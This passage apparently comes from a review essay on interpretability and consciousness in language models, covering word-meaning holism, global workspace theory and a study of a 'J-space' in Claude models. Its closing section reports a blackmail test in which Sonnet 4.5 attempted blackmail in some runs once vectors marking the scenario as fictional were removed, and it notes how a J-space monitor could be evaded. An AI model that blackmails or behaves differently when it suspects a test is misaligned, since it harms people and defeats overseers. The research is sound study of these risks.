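This is a good objection to inferring belief from one probe on one dataset, but a less convincing reason to put behaviour first, because behavioural evidence is fragile too. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a model can pass a test because similar questions were in its training data, and then fail when a trivial detail changes. Steering also exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic's behavioural tests had missed. Researchers could run a probe in the same varied contexts that Friedman and Duede recommend, although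 the pair rightly point out that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between mechanism and behaviour misleading, because a part of a mechanism has a function only in relation to what the system does.

### Whether words have meaning on their own

A similar dispute concerns the meanings of words. Holists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to many other words in the language. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains why language models seem to fit this view. Earlier systems such as Word2vec placed each word in a space of around 300 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together. The dimensions had no evident meaning of their own, so the position of "king" was informative only in relation to other words. Transformers work in much the same way, but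 they give each use of a word a position that depends on its context.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that holists have no sound way to compare meanings, because two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, and nothing determines which space is right. Grindrod and his colleagues reply that two spaces capture the same meaning for a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, regardless of its coordinates.

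Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative to holism, in which "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Meanings would then be built from a set of parts, and words would be neighbours because they share parts. Grindrod concludes that holism is still tenable as long as the features are countable.

The geometry alone cannot decide between the two pictures. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and two words have feature strengths $x_i$ and $y_i$, then

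$$h_1^\top h_2 = \sum_i x_i\,y_i,$$

so the features determine how close the words are. The reverse does not hold, because rotating the whole space changes which words point along a given direction but leaves all the distances the same. Finding the parts takes further evidence, such as which directions the later layers use.

That evidence is mixed. The Golden Gate Bridge feature works across languages, as a reusable part should. But dictionaries trained from different starting weights differ, so no single dictionary provides the stock of parts. Anthropic's two "green" features also differed mainly in their connections to other features, which is roughly what a holist would expect.

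## Global workspace: a privileged set of contents

At any moment, people can talk about and reason with only a little of what their brains store or process. In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain what distinguishes that information from the rest. He described the brain as a collection of specialised processes, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A selected piece of information enters a limited workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processes. According to the theory, people are conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting.

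Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a neural network model in 1998. They tested it on the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the ink color. Reading the word is automatic, but naming the color takes effort, and in the model only naming the color needs workspace neurons. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe these neurons as cells with long-range connections throughout the brain. They call the sudden entry of information into the workspace "ignition". Activity from a strong enough sight or sound amplifies itself about a quarter of a second later and spreads widely, whereas activity from one that is slightly too weak stays local and dies away.

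The theory predicts that the contents of a workspace have several functional properties:

- People can report them.
- People can deliberately bring them to mind and hold them there.
- They carry the intermediate steps of deliberate reasoning.
- Many different processes can use the same content.
- Automatic processes can do without them.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched for such contents in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with the first property, looking for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

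An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same word along a different direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference.

The researchers first calculate how a tiny change to the stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They then average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts:

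$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and apply the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Suppose that a layer represents "spider" along $(1, 0)$, and that later layers usually turn this into $(0, 1)$, the direction that the unembedding reads as "spider". The logit lens compares $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$ and gets a score of 0. The J-lens first multiplies by

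$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, and gets a score of 1.

In a single text, the effect of a direction depends partly on what that text requires. Averaging over many texts leaves the words that the direction generally makes the model more likely to produce. Another earlier tool, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question whose answer was "red", it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with the model's layers scaled from 0 to 100. On the same question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

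Every token has a J-lens vector $v_i$ at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that only a few of the vectors can produce:

$$\sum_{i\in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k,$$

with $k$ usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum. In effect this is a sparse dictionary, but nobody has to train it on activations or label its entries, because each entry belongs to a token.

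### Report and deliberate control

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activation, leaving the rest of it unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

This is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The remaining properties are better tests, since the definition of the lens does not involve them.

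To test deliberate control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "orange" during the copying. When they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The control is weaker than these examples suggest. In tests with fruit, other categories and arithmetic, mentioning the concept or sum in the prompt had nearly as much effect as telling the model to think about it. Something the model was told not to think about appeared in the J-space about as often as something the prompt only mentioned, and clearly less often only when the instruction called it irrelevant. A different experiment gives better evidence that the task affects the contents. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective, preceded by a request either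 to predict that word or to name its part of speech. When asked to predict the word, the model correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the J-lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

### Silent reasoning

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "ant" vector probably does not change the answer by containing some of the vector for "6".

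For the naming task and a set of 90 two-step questions, the researchers also obtained a direction for each concept by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They then split each direction into its J-space component and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
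| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up 6–7% of the directions' variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the questions. Most of what the model represents about a hidden step therefore lies outside the J-space, but it has little effect on the answer unless later layers copy it into the J-space.

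### One content, many uses

The theory also predicts that different processes can read the same content. When researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside the model, it answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this as evidence of a shared representation. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries, as in the France example, worked best and numbers worst. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. For small numbers, this means that either the model computes with them elsewhere or the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

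### What bypasses the J-space

The clearest results concern information that a model can use in two ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

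Line breaks are an even better example, because earlier work had already found the curve along which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

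To see what else depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would not simply block its answers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps, presumably because it could then reread them.

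This division only partly matches what people would call automatic. Translation suffered, for example, even though models see a lot of it in training. The researchers cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that automatic tasks in language models could be defined as those that don't need it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, whatever the experiments found. The Spanish and line-break experiments avoid this problem because they compare different uses of the same information.

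### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on a draft, and its researchers ran further experiments in response. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark and accept that the J-space is reportable, selective and limited, that many processes can use its contents, and that its wide connections resemble broadcasting. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying these vectors between tokens. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, the model correctly reported a concept they had added to its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

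Dehaene and Naccache were less convinced about ignition. In one of the added experiments, the researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions, but from about layer 38 the activation was usually close to that of one country or the other. This pattern, resembling ignition, appeared in the whole activation as well as in the J-space component. Llama-3.1-8B also jumped from one weekday to the next when researchers steered it in an early layer. Sharp transitions may therefore be common in these networks, whether or not they have a workspace.

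The J-space also seemed too large to Dehaene and Naccache. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But several vectors can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present after it had read only the first few, so it was probably representing the category.

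The theory predicts special workspace neurons in the brain, while the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. A more important difference is that the brain's workspace depends on recurrent activity, in which signals travel around loops between brain areas and can keep a thought active for as long as a person needs it. A transformer's layers contain no such loops.

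Dehaene and Naccache mention two things that partly make up for this. Successive layers can do successive steps of a calculation, as when the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 while Opus 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times 2+7$. The model's output also feeds back in as input, forming a loop, though only one token passes through it at a time. Attention can retrieve earlier activations directly, so a model has less need to keep a thought active. But a model does nothing without new input or output, whereas a resting brain stays active.

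They also proposed a test based on conditioning research, where people and animals seem to need conscious access to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction of "river" when other words separated it from "violin", but not when it followed directly.

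### Other commentaries and criticism

Anthropic published three commentaries together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, and they find strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced, partly because nobody has found out how information gets into the J-space. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense, connecting separate modules. The researchers did not try to show this in the study. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the J-lens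 selects vectors for their influence on later output, which may explain some of the vectors' unusually wide influence.

In the third commentary, Nanda prefers the term "cognitive space" for what holds intermediate results. Any model that works in several steps has to keep them in the residual stream, and if many circuits use a concept, it is efficient to give that concept one direction. Nanda is convinced that this space exists and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it.

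His group's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction, and the tests of translation and misspelt words worked. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or because the model is less capable. Swapping the answer in the two-step questions always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so those results do not show that Qwen used the hidden step. An independent project, *JLence*, has rebuilt the method for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

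The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. He argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that a workspace theory stripped to its minimum is only a theory of reportability, and scientifically trivial. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his other objections, including that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure and that the researchers chose the workspace's layer boundaries after seeing the data.

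The researchers concede both of these points. Hoel is also right that a representation can be reportable without being part of a global workspace. But reportability alone does not explain why the same swap changes the model's answer about a passage's language and leaves its Spanish intact. His criticism weakens the case for the name "global workspace" more than it weakens the evidence for a privileged set of representations.

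### Access and experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and action, while a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim to have found several functional properties of access consciousness, but they take no position on how access relates to experience.

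Dehaene and Naccache doubt that anything about experience would remain to be explained after a full account of access. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness on a functional view, but stress that it lacks others, such as a body and a lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability has produced. They remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, which might require, for example, living tissue or feelings that depend on a body. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the findings do not settle the question.

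In one experiment, removing part of Sonnet 4.5's J-space made it describe its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. The same happened when it described how someone else felt on opening a letter, so the change shows that the J-space supports a way of writing about experience in general, not just the model's descriptions of itself.

### A small part of what there is to read

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features point along it, and the others mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. The J-lens picks up only the verbal part of the model's processing. This division resembles Smolensky's distinction between conscious rule-following and intuition.

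J-lens vectors are therefore good units for finding out what a model is reasoning about, but poor for explaining how it handles grammar or decides where to break lines. They also miss concepts that take more than one token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, which is the binding problem again.

Reasoning in the J-space may matter most for safety work. In a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the vectors for such words. Nanda cautions that the removal may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing those words in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the J-space could miss misbehaviour that a model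 has practised until it no longer needs the J-space. The lens similarly misses the character count when the model is only breaking lines.
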